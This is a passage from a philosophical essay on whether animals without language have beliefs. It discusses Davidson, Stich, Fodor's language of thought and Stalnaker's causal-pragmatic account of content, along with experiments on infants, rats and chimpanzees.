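2. A creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief must have a language.
4. So a creature without a language has no intentional states.

Davidson supports the second premise with an example about surprise. In it, I believe there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty the pocket and find none. Being surprised takes more than a change of belief. I must also notice the contrast between my old belief and my new one, and to notice this is to have a belief about a belief. Davidson holds that anyone with a general stock of beliefs can be surprised in this way, so anyone with beliefs must have the concept of belief.

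The third premise rests on the idea that a belief can be true or false. Someone with the concept of belief therefore understands that the world may differ from what they take it to be. Davidson suggests that we acquire this understanding through communication, because two speakers can understand each other only if they take themselves to be talking about the same world. He compares this to triangulation. As *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011) explains, a surveyor can calculate the distance to an object by taking bearings on it from both ends of a baseline of known length, but not from a single bearing. In Davidson's comparison, two creatures are at the ends of the baseline, and the baseline is language. He admits that he does not know how to prove that communication is the only way to acquire the concept, and he puts "argument" in quotation marks when he applies it to his own reasoning.

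Malcolm distinguished merely thinking that the cat is in the oak from having the thought that it is, by which he meant being aware of thinking so. He agreed that having the thought requires language, but said that dogs can think without language. Davidson denies that a creature can think something without having the thought.

Roskies objects that "concept of belief" has several meanings, and that no single meaning makes both the second and third premises true. In the most demanding sense, a creature has the concept only if it can pass what psychologists call a false-belief test. In a typical version, a child sees someone put a toy in one place and leave, sees another person move it, and has to say where the first person will look for it. Most psychologists think children pass at about age four. But children of two or three can already tell us that they think the ball is under the bed, so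 they have beliefs without the concept, and the second premise is false. However, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that fifteen-month-old infants show some grasp of false belief when the test requires no words. If they are right, the concept does not require much language, which casts doubt on the third premise instead.

In the least demanding sense, to have the concept of belief is only to appreciate that things may not be as one takes them to be. Roskies thinks Davidson had this sense in mind, because he treats surprise as proof of the concept. She then cites experiments on surprise in infants. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen and placed a second toy behind the screen as they watched. Sometimes she secretly removed one toy before lowering the screen. The infants looked longer when they saw one toy than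 when they saw two. Researchers got similar results when they used the same method with monkeys. If longer looking indicates surprise, human infants can be surprised well before they can speak, and so can animals that never speak.

These experiments are weaker evidence against Davidson than Roskies suggests. An infant may look longer because the scene doesn't match what it was prepared to see, without thinking that it was wrong. Davidson said that surprise requires more than a change of belief, so he could deny that these infants are surprised in his sense. But he would then have to explain why every believer must be capable of surprise in this demanding sense. This is the weakest point in his argument, and no experiment is needed to see it. Suppose the cat mews in the maple, and Malcolm's dog runs across and barks there instead. The dog seems to have changed its mind about the cat, but it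 is hard to see why it must also have an opinion about its own mind.

Roskies also considers a sense between these two, in which a creature has the concept if it can ascribe mental states to others. She cites a study by Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) of animals competing for food. When a dominant male was present, subordinate animals approached the food only if he could not see it. (Roskies calls the animals rhesus monkeys, but the study was about chimpanzees.) This suggests that an animal without a language can keep track of what another animal sees. However, the subordinates may simply have learned that approaching food in front of a dominant male leads to trouble, and even if they do track what he sees, they may not ascribe beliefs to him. Roskies concedes that the evidence about belief is less settled.

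She has a better objection to triangulation. The baseline need not be language, since two animals that hunt together also respond to the same prey and to each other. And I must already take another creature to be part of a world outside my mind before I can use it to learn that there is such a world.

### Fido's bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, starts from a case that seems as easy as Malcolm's. Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. We say that he believes there is a meaty bone buried in the yard and wants to get it. Stich thinks we have much the same grounds for saying this as for explaining why a man who likes beer goes to the refrigerator. In both cases we apply the theory that beliefs and desires together produce action. Given how closely related people and dogs are, it would be remarkable if this theory were true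 of people but didn't apply to dogs at all.

The first problem in describing Fido's belief is the word "bone". Fido has no idea what bones are for or where they come from. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale. He couldn't tell a real bone from a good plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein, and nothing we did would count as explaining the difference to him. If a human being were as ignorant about bones as this, we would not say that he had beliefs about them. The same goes for meat, yards and burying, so we can't find any words to complete "Fido believes that ...".

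Stich's explanation is that we are comfortable ascribing a belief with a specific content only if we can assume that the subject has a broad network of related beliefs that largely matches our own. He credits Davidson with a similar observation, but Davidson requires the related beliefs to be mostly true, while Stich requires them to be mostly shared with the ascriber. Stich's reason is that a subject who lacks most of our beliefs is as hard to describe as one who has false ones.

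Davidson concludes that dogs have no beliefs, while Stich concludes that we can't say what they believe, which is compatible with their believing something. Stich points out that a scientist in the distant future may hold theories so unlike ours that we couldn't state them, and it would be perverse to infer that she believes nothing.

But beliefs that nobody can state are peculiar. We normally say that a belief is true if and only if things are as the that-clause states, so without a that-clause we have no obvious way to call the belief true or false. We could then no longer say that the dog at the oak in Malcolm's story is mistaken, although its mistake was the reason for supposing it had a belief. Stich thinks that our concept of belief combines a causal role with a content that we can state, and that it doesn't settle whether a state with only the causal role is a belief. He ends by adapting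 a remark of his young son's, that animals have beliefs "a little bit" and a little bit they don't.

### De re reports and rough reports

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong had already tried to solve this problem in 1973, by treating reports about animals as transparent. When we say that a dog believes that its master is at the door, we use our own concepts to pick out the master, the door and the relation between them. The dog has a belief with the structure R(*a*, *b*), in which

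- *a* is a canine concept that picks out the man we call the dog's master;
- *b* is a canine concept that picks out the thing we call the door;
- R is a canine concept that applies to the same pairs of things, or nearly the same pairs, as our word "at".

On this account we can talk about the dog's belief without knowing its exact content. Armstrong thought animal psychologists might need generations to discover that content.

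Stich makes two objections. The minor one is that no form of words in English behaves as Armstrong requires. A de re report lets us exchange names and descriptions of the thing the belief is about, but not the predicate. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman will audit his class, and the only person who will audit it is also the only person who has ever seen a giant panda born in captivity. Even on a de re reading, it doesn't follow that Jones believes that the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Armstrong needs to exchange predicates too, because his canine concept R has to match ours only in the things it applies to. Stich grants that Armstrong could avoid this problem by inventing a new verb, "believes\*", with the required logic.

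His main objection is that generations of research would not help. Suppose psychologists have worked out exactly which objects set off Fido's bone-recognising behaviour, and have listed the relevant properties, P₁ to Pₙ, covering shape, texture, hardness and the chemistry of smell. Fido now sees an object with all of them and tenses with anticipation. We can't report that he believes there is a bone in front of him, for the reasons already given. We also can't report that he believes there is an object in front of him that is P₁, P₂ and so on, because only someone who knows geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. The list specifies which things fall under Fido's concept, but we still lack a sentence that expresses his belief.

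Stich is right that the list is not itself the content, but it is an exaggeration to say that it brings us no closer to specifying the content. If Fido is indifferent to a bone that has lost its smell and delighted by a piece of wood that smells like a bone, then "Fido believes there is something in front of him that smells good to chew" is a better report than "Fido believes there is a bone in front of him", even if neither is exact. Whether that helps depends on how exact a belief report has to be.

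Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, argue that philosophers have demanded more of belief reports about animals than of those about people. In their example, a boy called Davy comes home crying after his first day at school, and his mother says that Davy thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Davy doesn't know his teacher's name, so this is not how he thinks of her, but the report still explains why he is crying. They also argue that the appeal to surrounding beliefs would count against reports about people too. No two people have the same network of beliefs, and ours overlaps only partly with that of someone who lived two thousand years ago. If a report had to capture a content fixed by the whole network, we could never correctly report anyone's beliefs but our own. Since we go on reporting other people's beliefs, some degree of similarity must be enough.

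They add that we adjust for the subject when we interpret such reports. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we don't assume that she could define "uncle", but the report still explains why she is painting him a picture. Similarly, we can take "The dog believes that the cat is in the oak" to describe the state of an animal with a dog's understanding of cats.

Stich can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that he asked only for a network that largely matches ours, as Starzak and Newen acknowledge in a footnote. The three-year-old, unlike the dog, will share most of our network before long. So the disagreement is about how much overlap is enough. Starzak and Newen think that people and many animals share a good deal, including the ability to recognise objects, to treat them as lasting things, and to notice that one thing can have several properties.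 That seems enough for a report about where a cat went, but it is much less clear that it would be enough for a report about bones as such.

In *Alleged problems in attributing beliefs, and intentionality, to animals*, the logician Richard Routley argued that many of the supposed problems arise from linguistic accounts of belief, and that a deeper source is the conviction that humans differ in kind from other animals. In his view, philosophers now deny that animals have concepts much as they once denied that animals have souls. This diagnosis is plausible for the oldest-tree argument, which requires the dog to have something that corresponds to a property of our sentences. It fits Stich less well, because he accepts that a dog's states may work just as beliefs do and locates the problem in how we habitually report beliefs. Even if prejudice made an argument attractive, the argument may still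 be sound.

### Substitution without words

Davidson did not consider one way to answer his question about the oldest tree. "The oak" and "the oldest tree in sight" refer to the same tree on the afternoon of the chase, but we can arrange for them to refer to different trees and then watch what the dog does. This is a behavioural substitution test, in which we change one property of a thing, keep the others the same, and see which property the subject's behaviour follows.

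An experimenter could try the substitution test on the dog using several trees in tubs on wheels. An oak stands on the left and a maple on the right. The oak is older, and the experimenter has rubbed its trunk with a cloth from the cat's basket. The dog watches the cat run towards the oak until a screen hides both trees. Behind the screen, an assistant carries the cat away and makes one of the changes below. Then the experimenter removes the screen and lets the dog go.

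| Change behind the screen | The dog barks at the tree on the left if it follows | The dog barks at another tree if it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel in a still older tree at the far right | place, species or smell | age |
| Swap the positions of the oak and the maple | place | species, smell or age |
| Clean the cat's scent off the oak and rub it on the maple | place, species or age | smell |
| Put an equally old maple with the cat's scent on the left, and a younger oak without it on the right | place, smell or age | species |

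A dog that goes left every time is going by location. The experimenter would also have to run trials in which the cat goes right, in case the dog just prefers turning left. She would need to test many dogs, since one may rely on sight and another on smell.

Suppose the results favour place. Then "The dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight" is a bad report if we mean it de dicto, because the tree's age makes no difference to what the dog does, even though the tree it saw the cat approach was the oldest. "The dog believes that the cat went up the tree over there" is a much better report. Both descriptions pick out the same tree, but the dog's behaviour gives us a reason to prefer the second, even though the dog cannot speak. The fourth step of Davidson's argument, that nothing about a dog settles which description to use, is therefore false for at least some pairs of descriptions.

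The test doesn't pick out a single content, because it can only separate properties that the experimenter can separate. She can move the tree from its place, but she can't separate it from its trunk and branches, so she can't decide between "tree" and "trunk with branches". (Someone who takes contents to be sets of possible situations, rather than something like sentences, may think there is nothing to decide.) A negative result can also mislead, because the dog may notice that the tree is an oak but have no use for that fact while chasing a cat.

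A more important limitation is that the behavioural substitution test cannot show whether the dog has beliefs at all. It can identify the property to which a subject responds even if the subject believes nothing. Starzak and Newen describe ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid, which dead ants give off. We can apply the test to these ants by separating the smell from death. When the biologist E. O. Wilson dabbed oleic acid on live ants, their nestmates carried the kicking ants out too. The ants respond to the smell, but this does not show that they have a belief about oleic acid, since a fixed link between a smell and a movement explains everything they do.

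To find out whether a response comes from a belief, we also have to change what the subject wants and what else it has learned. Starzak and Newen's criterion is whether the animal can use the same information for many different purposes. A man who believes the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to protect his skin, depending on what he wants. In the ant, a single smell leads to a single routine. The piping plover, a small shorebird that pretends to have a broken wing to lead predators away from its nest, is a harder case because it can learn which people are harmless. But it uses what it has learned only to decide whether to put on the display, so Starzak and Newen conclude that its representation of predators is still tied to one kind of action. Vervet monkeys link eagles, snakes and leopards tightly to particular responses, but they use what they know about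 their companions in many ways. On this view, states can be more or less like beliefs, so there may be no sharp line that puts the dog on one side or the other.

### Rats, food and levers

In the early 1980s, the Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Christopher Adams devised an experiment that changes what an animal wants without changing its task, a method psychologists call outcome devaluation. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind in the same chamber without having to work for it. In separate sessions without the lever, the experimenters made the rats ill after they had eaten one of the foods, so that they came to dislike it. For some rats this was the earned food, and for others it was the free food. When the rats went back to the lever, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free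 food.

The experimenters gave no food during this final test, so the rats could not have learned during it that pressing produced a food they now disliked. All the rats had been ill and had eaten both foods in the chamber, so a general aversion to the chamber can't explain the difference either. If training had only linked the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing it, the new dislike should have made no difference. The rats seem to have retained some information about which food the lever produced and combined it with how they now felt about that food.

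Adams found that after 100 rewarded lever presses, rats pressed less once they disliked the food, but after 500 they went on pressing as before. The same movement can therefore depend on the value of its result early in training and become a habit later, and an observer who saw only the pressing could not tell which it was.

The experiment bears on Davidson's claim that explanations in terms of belief and desire describe a richer pattern than the behaviour of animals requires. In the lightly trained rats, two states with separate causes combine to produce an action, as the theory of belief and desire describes. Association could also explain the result. Pressing may have become linked to an image or other trace of the food, and this trace inhibits the movement once the food has become unpleasant. On this account, the rat has no belief that pressing *causes* food to appear, but it does represent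 a particular food, so the account is still more complex than a reflex. Stich's difficulty remains on either explanation, because we know that the rats distinguished one food from the other, but not whether they did so by taste, texture or smell.

Starzak and Newen discuss rats in a maze with eight arms. The rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, they will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday. Starzak and Newen argue that the rats store what the food is, where it is and when it will be there as separate components, which they can recombine when the arrangement changes, rather than just following a routine triggered by a combination of cues. They cite a study by Jonathon Crystal and colleagues (2013) in which, as they describe it, rats treated one maze as two independent systems of three arms each and ignored the other two arms. This is evidence against a single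 fixed routine, though the rats could have learned two sets of cues instead. Starzak and Newen are arguing against the premise that we can't ascribe any specific content to an animal. When we say that the rat expects chocolate in arm 7 at midday, we ascribe a specific content and can predict where the rat will go, but we learn little about what chocolate is to a rat.

### Chimpanzees and undermined evidence

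None of these experiments bears on Davidson's claim that a believer must grasp the difference between what it believes and what is true. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published a study in *Science* that comes closer. They gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one of two containers, then evidence that it was in the other. The chimpanzees tended to change their choice if the new evidence was stronger and keep their first choice if it was weaker, so they were not just following the latest clue.

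The researchers also looked at what happens when something undermines the evidence. Suppose a chimpanzee hears a rattle when someone shakes a box, and chooses that box. It then learns that the box contains a stone, which would have rattled whether or not there was food inside. The chimpanzee has lost its reason for thinking the box contains food, but it has no evidence that the box doesn't. An animal that then switches to the other box seems to be sensitive to the connection between a belief and the evidence for it, and not only to the number of clues for each box. Schleihauf and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees weigh evidence reflectively.

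If they are right, the study counts against Davidson's third premise, because a chimpanzee would then have, without language, something close to the concept of a belief that might be mistaken. On a more modest reading, the sight of the stone may simply weaken the link between the rattle and food, so that the chimpanzee now favours the other box. A chimpanzee could also reason only about the boxes, concluding that the noise doesn't mean food because a stone makes it. It need not think about its own beliefs to do this. On this reading Davidson could keep his third premise, but the second would look less plausible, since the chimpanzee would be revising its beliefs sensibly in the light of evidence without having the concept of belief.

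## Two accounts of representation, modelled on language or on action

An experiment may show that a dog responds to a tree's location but not its age. Whether this is evidence about the content of the dog's belief depends on what gives mental states their content. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker contrasted two general answers in his book *Inquiry* (1984). Field (1986), in *Robert Stalnaker, Inquiry*, describes the book as groundwork for a theory of how we form, test and revise beliefs.

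### Stalnaker's two pictures

One account, which Stalnaker called the linguistic picture, takes linguistic expressions to be the basic kind of representation. It holds that thoughts represent the world because they resemble such expressions or stand in some relation to them. On this account, the belief that the cat is in the oak is about a cat because it resembles a sentence about a cat or is connected to one in the right way.

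The other answer, the pragmatic picture, starts from the idea that we ascribe beliefs and desires to creatures to explain their actions. We should therefore understand what a state represents through its part in such explanations. Sentences may be added to the account later, for creatures that use them.

On one version of the linguistic picture, a belief report is correct only if the believer is disposed to assert, or assent to, a sentence with the right structure. This is close to the translation test. In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, Stalnaker (1990) applies this view to an imaginary species of solitary Martians, which hatch from eggs long after their single parents have died and never meet another of their kind. They observe, calculate, experiment and form hypotheses about their own history, but they remember so well that they never need to write anything down. If belief reports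 describe what a subject is disposed to say, every report of a Martian's beliefs is false. We could ask instead what the Martians would say if they had a language, but the answer would depend on which language we imagined for them.

Davidson, who argued that thought requires communication, could reply that such Martians are impossible. Anyone without an independent argument like his should find it odd to deny them beliefs just because they have no one to talk to. So the linguistic picture is more plausible if it doesn't depend on speech.

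### The language of thought

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor developed such a version in 1975. According to his language of thought hypothesis, as stated in Crane's *The Language of Thought* (1990), anyone who has a belief, desire or hope with a certain content has a sentence of a mental language, with that content, "written" in the head. Its defenders mean this literally, and take the sentences to be physical structures in the brain whose parts stand for things and combine according to rules. To believe that the cat is in the oak is to store one of these sentences as a belief. To want the cat to be there is to store the same sentence as a desire, so that it guides action towards making the sentence true.

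Fodor had several arguments for the hypothesis. One is that the abilities to think different thoughts come in groups. Anyone who can think that the dog is chasing the cat can also think that the cat is chasing the dog, as we should expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. Another is that computers show how a physical mechanism can reason. A machine that responds only to the shapes of symbols can derive true sentences from other true sentences if its rules are well chosen, so a brain that stores sentences could do this too.

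The hypothesis also explains Lois's mistake simply. She has two mental names for one man, and she stores a sentence containing one name without storing the matching sentence containing the other. The hypothesis can therefore explain why she believes something about Superman that she doesn't believe about Clark Kent without appealing to her speech.

Fodor thought the mental language can't be English or French. To learn the word "cat", a child has to form and test hypotheses about what it applies to, so she must already be able to represent cats. If she did this in another learned language, we would have to ask how she learned that one. The argument commits Fodor to a great many innate concepts, which is one reason others reject it. He also thought the idea that we think in public languages could be refuted more quickly, since some creatures without one can think.

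Fodor therefore treated animal thought as evidence for his theory, and under that theory a dog's inability to speak is no objection to its having beliefs. The theory also offers an answer to Davidson's question about the oldest tree in sight. The dog might have a mental expression for the oak but none for age, and this would be a fact about its brain even though the dog could never report it.

But nobody can yet read sentences in a dog's brain, or in a person's, and we don't seem to need such a discovery to report their beliefs. Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, describes the danger as making belief reports depend on a "thorny empirical hypothesis". Stalnaker makes the point with Angus, who believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. Angus says so when asked. When he wanted to go to either city, didn't care which, and wanted to travel as few miles as possible,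 he went to Liverpool. Suppose that his brain stores this geography as a map and contains no sentence with the structure of "Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London". We would hardly conclude that he lacks the belief.

Defenders of inner sentences can reply that Angus has the belief implicitly. Everyone believes that no aardvark weighs more than an aircraft carrier, though few people can have stored that sentence, and we may count such beliefs as dispositions to form the sentence when the question comes up. Stalnaker answers that Angus need not form the sentence even then. Angus has to process the English question, but he can answer it by consulting his map. The example shows that we can report a belief without making any claim about the form in which the brain stores it. It doesn't show that brains store no sentences, and Stalnaker accepts that there may be good evidence that they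 store some.

### Ramsey's chicken

A simple example of the pragmatic picture comes from Frank Ramsey's paper "Facts and Propositions" (1927). Ramsey thought we could say that a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous and mean only that it avoids such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. So he suggested that we might call any set of actions a belief that *p* if *p* is the necessary and sufficient condition for those actions to be useful. The belief is then true if *p* holds.

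On this account, the chicken can have a belief without a sentence in its head or in a language of its own. But Ramsey mentioned the chicken only in passing and went on to discuss beliefs that people express in words.

As it stands, his suggestion has an obvious gap. Whether an action is useful depends on what the creature wants. Avoiding poisonous caterpillars is useful to a chicken that wants to stay well, but it would be useless to one that wanted to be ill. Stalnaker filled the gap by defining belief and desire together. Stanley quotes his definitions, which amount to the following:

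- A creature desires that *p* if it is disposed to do things that would tend to make *p* true, supposing all its beliefs were true.
- A creature believes that *p* if it is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing *p* and all its other beliefs were true.

On these definitions, we can say that Malcolm's dog believes the cat is in the oak, because it wants to be near the cat and runs to the oak, which would satisfy that desire if the cat were there. The cat is in the maple, so the dog's belief is false and its action fails. The definitions allow for mistakes, and they tie a belief's truth to the success of the actions it produces. They define belief and desire in terms of each other, but this need not be a vicious circle, since we can define both at once by the method of Ramsey and Lewis.

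### One action, many explanations

Defining the two states together brings a different problem. If we may choose the belief and the desire freely, we can usually find many pairs that fit the same action. Three pairs would explain why the dog ran to the oak:

| The dog believes that | The dog wants | So it runs to |
|---|---|---|
| the cat is in the oak | to be near the cat | the oak |
| the cat is in the maple | to keep away from the cat | the oak |
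| the postman is in the oak | to be near the postman | the oak |

More observations will eliminate some of these pairs. If the dog runs straight at the cat whenever it sees the cat in the open, we will stop supposing that the dog wants to keep away. But Stalnaker gave an example, quoted in *Three Views of Language & the Mind* (Speaks 2003), to show that further observations of behaviour need not be enough. Mary is angry at her neighbour Fred. She wants him to suffer and believes that he will if she plays her cello badly at three in the morning. On a perverse alternative hypothesis, she wants Albert to suffer and believes that Albert will suffer if she plays.

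Suppose we object that Mary later goes next door to see how miserable Fred looks. A supporter of the perverse hypothesis will reply that she expects to find Albert there. The supporter can replace any belief or desire about Fred with one about Albert, and the beliefs and desires will still fit together in the same way and lead to the same actions. By the definitions alone, nothing would make it true that Mary is angry at Fred rather than Albert, whom she may never have met. Stalnaker thought this was plainly wrong, and he seems right.

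### What a belief indicates

The obvious difference between Fred and Albert is that Fred had something to do with how Mary came to be angry. Stalnaker therefore added a condition about causes. The rings of a tree indicate its age, because under suitable conditions the tree has forty rings only if it has lived for forty years, and has them for that reason. Similarly, he proposed, a creature believes that *p* only if it is in a state that meets two requirements:

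- under optimal conditions, the creature would be in the state only if *p*;
- under optimal conditions, it would be in the state because *p*, or because of something that entails *p*.

Mary's state depends on what Fred does and does not depend on what Albert does, so the perverse hypothesis fails.

The phrase "under optimal conditions" allows for error. Without it, a belief's content would be whatever causes the belief. The dog gets into its present state when a cat runs up the oak, but also when a cat swerves unseen at the last moment. The content of its belief would then be that the cat is in the oak *or* has swerved unseen, and the dog would be right in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Under optimal conditions, a cat doesn't swerve unseen, so only a cat in the oak would put the dog in that state. The content of the belief is therefore that the cat is in the oak,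 which is false on the afternoon of the chase.

We have to describe optimal conditions without calling them the conditions in which the dog's beliefs are true, or the account will be circular. Speaks points out that even excluding illusions is awkward, since an illusion seems to be an experience that represents things wrongly. For a single case, we can describe the conditions without mentioning belief. The dog's eyes work, it is daylight, and nothing comes between the dog and the cat in the last few yards. In his later paper, Stalnaker speaks of "normal" conditions and regards it as an empirical question which conditions are normal for a given creature. This is reasonable as a research programme, but it leaves open whether anyone can give a general description that covers every belief.

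Indication is also not enough for belief. Stalnaker remarks that a bald head may be shiny enough to reflect its surroundings, and Speaks adds that the temperature of a pavement indicates the temperature of the air above it. Nobody ascribes beliefs to either, because what their states indicate does not guide any action aimed at satisfying a desire. Stalnaker called his theory causal-pragmatic because it has two parts. Connections with the world give a state its content, and connections with action, through desire, make it a belief. Whether a thermostat satisfies both parts is a separate question.

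### Four situations and two trees

If representing does not require sentences, we need another way to specify contents. Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited* begins from the idea that to represent the world is to divide the ways it might be into those that fit the representation and those that do not. We can then take the content of a state to be the set of possible situations in which things are as the state represents them. A belief is true if the actual situation belongs to the set.

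Consider four situations, which differ in where the cat is and in which tree is the oldest in sight:

| Situation | The cat is in | The oldest tree is | "The cat is in the oak" | "The cat is in the oldest tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the oak | the oak | True | True |
| 2 | the oak | the maple | True | False |
| 3 | the maple | the oak | False | False |
| 4 | the maple | the maple | False | True |

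The content of the sentence about the oak is the set {1, 2}. The content of the sentence about the oldest tree is {1, 4}. The actual situation is 3, so both sentences are false.

Suppose the dog can tell the two trees apart but is indifferent to their ages. Its states can then distinguish situations 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, but not 1 from 2. The people watching from the window take it for granted that the oak is the oldest tree, so they are considering only situations 1 and 3. Of these, "the cat is in the oak" and "the cat is in the oldest tree" are both true only in 1. If Davidson asks which of the two the dog really believes, the observers can answer that they have ascribed only one belief, whichever sentence they used.

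The contents differ once situations 2 and 4 matter. Suppose a forester missed the chase and hears from a reliable friend that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which has the content {1, 4}. She also believes that the oak is the oldest, which has the content {1, 3}. Only situation 1 is in both sets, so she goes to the oak and stands beside the dog. Then she examines the trunks, decides that the maple is older and walks over to it, but the dog stays at the oak. When we consider all four situations, {1, 2} fits the dog better than {1, 4}, so we should no longer report its belief by mentioning the oldest tree. A behavioural substitution test is meant to detect this sort of difference.

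If every situation with a tree is also one with a trunk and branches, then on Stalnaker's view "tree" and "trunk with branches" describe the same content. So an observer who cannot decide between them has not missed any fact about the dog.

The same approach weakens Stich's objection that only someone who knew chemistry could believe that a bone has the properties to which Fido responds. If contents are sets of situations, we need chemistry to describe the set, but Fido can be in a state that distinguishes those situations from others without knowing any chemistry. Stich can still answer that "believes", in its ordinary sense, requires more than this, and perhaps it sometimes does.

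*Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a University of Toronto dissertation, applies this reply generally. Its target is what it calls the specificity argument, which holds that an animal without a language has no beliefs because we can't say precisely enough what they would be. The dissertation argues that the argument fails if contents are not linguistic in nature. But it prefers Jon Barwise and John Perry's theory, which builds contents from limited situations instead of complete possible worlds, on the grounds that Stalnaker's version has serious problems of its own.

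### Necessary truths and names

The best-known of these problems concerns mathematics. Mathematical truths are true in every possible situation, so on this account they all have the same content, the set of all possible situations. Stanley infers that anyone who knows that 0 = 0 would then already know all of mathematics.

Names raise a similar problem. Stalnaker agrees with Mill's followers that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses, so "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" are true in the same situations and have the same content. If belief reports simply relate people to such contents, Lois believes both or neither, and the standard example of opacity is not an example of it.

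Stalnaker replies that the words we use might have had other meanings, and that not knowing facts about the world often means not knowing what words stand for. Let *i* be the situation in the comics, in which one man has both names. Let *j* be a situation of the kind Lois thinks she is in, where "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name two different men. The table shows what happens to the sentence "Superman is Clark Kent".

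| Someone says it in | Is what it expresses there true in *i*? | Is what it expresses there true in *j*? |
|---|---|---|
| *i* | Yes | Yes |
| *j* | No | No |

In *i* the names stand for one man, who could not have been anyone but himself, so the sentence expresses something true in every situation. In *j* they stand for two different men, so it expresses something true in none. Neither row describes anything that Lois could usefully learn. The diagonal from top left to bottom right, which has "Yes" for *i* and "No" for *j*, represents what Stalnaker calls the diagonal proposition. This is true in a situation if what the sentence would express there is true there. Somebody who tells Lois that Superman is Clark Kent wants to exclude situations like *j*, and the diagonal proposition does that. Stalnaker's own example is "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which contains two ancient names for Venus.

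A dog might make Lois's kind of mistake, even though the diagonal proposition depends on what words mean. We can describe *j* without using the names, as a situation in which one man wears a cape and another wears glasses. Similarly, a dog that knows its master's footsteps but barks at him when he wears a carnival mask might take one man to be two. Its state rules in situations with two men, and we can describe those situations without attributing any words to the dog.

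Mathematics is harder, because there is no possible situation in which seventeen is not a prime number. In his later paper, Stalnaker suggests that mathematical beliefs are partly about representations. He imagines English speakers who count in base eight, so they write 8 as "10" and call it "ten". A child says "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". In our notation, his sentence means that 22 × 64 = 1408. But it would be misleading to report that he believes this, because the multiplication is easy in his notation and not in ours. His belief seems to depend on how his notation represents the numbers.

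The ancient Greeks had no beliefs about our numerals, so the suggestion has to explain how they could share our belief that the square root of two is irrational. Stalnaker answers that their representations and ours may have a common structure. This seems possible, though it brings structured representations back into the explanation of thought. The solitary Martians would need them too, because a Martian could work out that seventeen is prime before proving anything about triangles. The pragmatic picture can allow this, provided that some beliefs are about these representations but not every belief gets its content from them.

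Stalnaker accepts these difficulties because, he argues, his account of belief requires coarse contents. If a state indicates *p*, it also indicates anything that is true in exactly the same situations, and actions that would satisfy a creature's desires in those situations would do so however we describe the situations. He admits that if he had introduced sets of situations merely to organise our intuitions about belief, the examples would show that he had chosen the wrong device.

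Speaks notices a possible way out, which is to use "because" so that a state can occur because *p* without occurring because *q*, even when *p* and *q* are necessarily equivalent. Explanations within mathematics often seem to work this way. Stalnaker did not intend "because" in that sense, but a defender of the pragmatic picture who used it that way could keep the connection with action and adopt finer-grained contents.

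### Failures of deduction

A related objection is that Stalnaker's account apparently implies that people believe everything that follows from what they believe, which they do not. If *p* entails *q*, every situation in the set for *p* is also in the set for *q*, so the set for "*p* and *q*" is the same as the set for *p*. Anyone who believes *p* therefore believes "*p* and *q*", and so believes *q*.

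Part of Stalnaker's answer is that a person's beliefs may be in separate compartments. Lois may believe that the staff meeting is on the first Tuesday of the month, and believe that today is the first Tuesday, and still go out to lunch when the meeting begins. Each of these two belief states excludes some situations, but she has not combined them into a single state that excludes everything that either one does, so she doesn't believe that the meeting is today. The same answer could apply to a dog that has seen food go into one of two boxes, sees that the left one is empty, and doesn't go to the right one.

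Compartments explain how someone can fail to put two beliefs together, but they are no help when a single belief is enough. Speaks develops an objection by Hartry Field that depends on this. Take Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two others raised to the same power. A student who understands this sentence may not believe the theorem. Stalnaker says that what she lacks is a belief about the sentence, namely that it is true. The objection then runs as follows:

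1. The student knows what the sentence means.
2. The theorem is true in every possible situation.
3. So in every situation in which the sentence has that meaning, it is true.
4. On Stalnaker's account, anyone who believes that the sentence has that meaning therefore believes that it is true.
5. So the student believes that the sentence is true, although we supposed that she does not.

Field's original version combined the belief about meaning with a belief in the theorem, so Stalnaker could reply that the two beliefs were in different compartments. Speaks's version needs only the belief about meaning.

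Stalnaker could reject the first step. He holds that anyone who believes one of two equivalent statements without believing the other must be ignorant of the content of at least one of them. On this view, the student doesn't fully know what the sentence expresses, although she can define every word and explain it to her friends. The reply is consistent, but it sets a very high standard for understanding mathematics. It is strange to say that the mathematicians who tried for more than three centuries to prove Fermat's theorem did not know what they were trying to prove until they succeeded. This objection matters less for theories about dogs and cats, since few of the animals' apparent beliefs are about necessary truths.

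### Field's inner sentences

Field also had a positive reason to prefer the linguistic picture. In a 1978 paper he asked how a physical creature could be related to a proposition, which is an abstract object, and he proposed to divide the relation into two. A person believes that *p* if the person is related to an inner sentence in a certain way, which he called believing\*, and that sentence means that *p*. Psychology can explain the first part by studying how brains store and use sentences. A theory of reference can explain the second by showing how the parts of the sentence stand for things. Without parts that combine, we would seem to need a separate explanation for each of the countless things a person can believe.

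Stalnaker replied in *Inquiry* with a comparison to physical quantities. A stone that weighs five kilograms is related to the number five without containing a numeral. We can use numbers to describe weights because weights, like numbers, can be ordered and added. Similarly, we may be able to use sets of possible situations to describe a creature's states because those states vary with the situations and combine to guide its actions.

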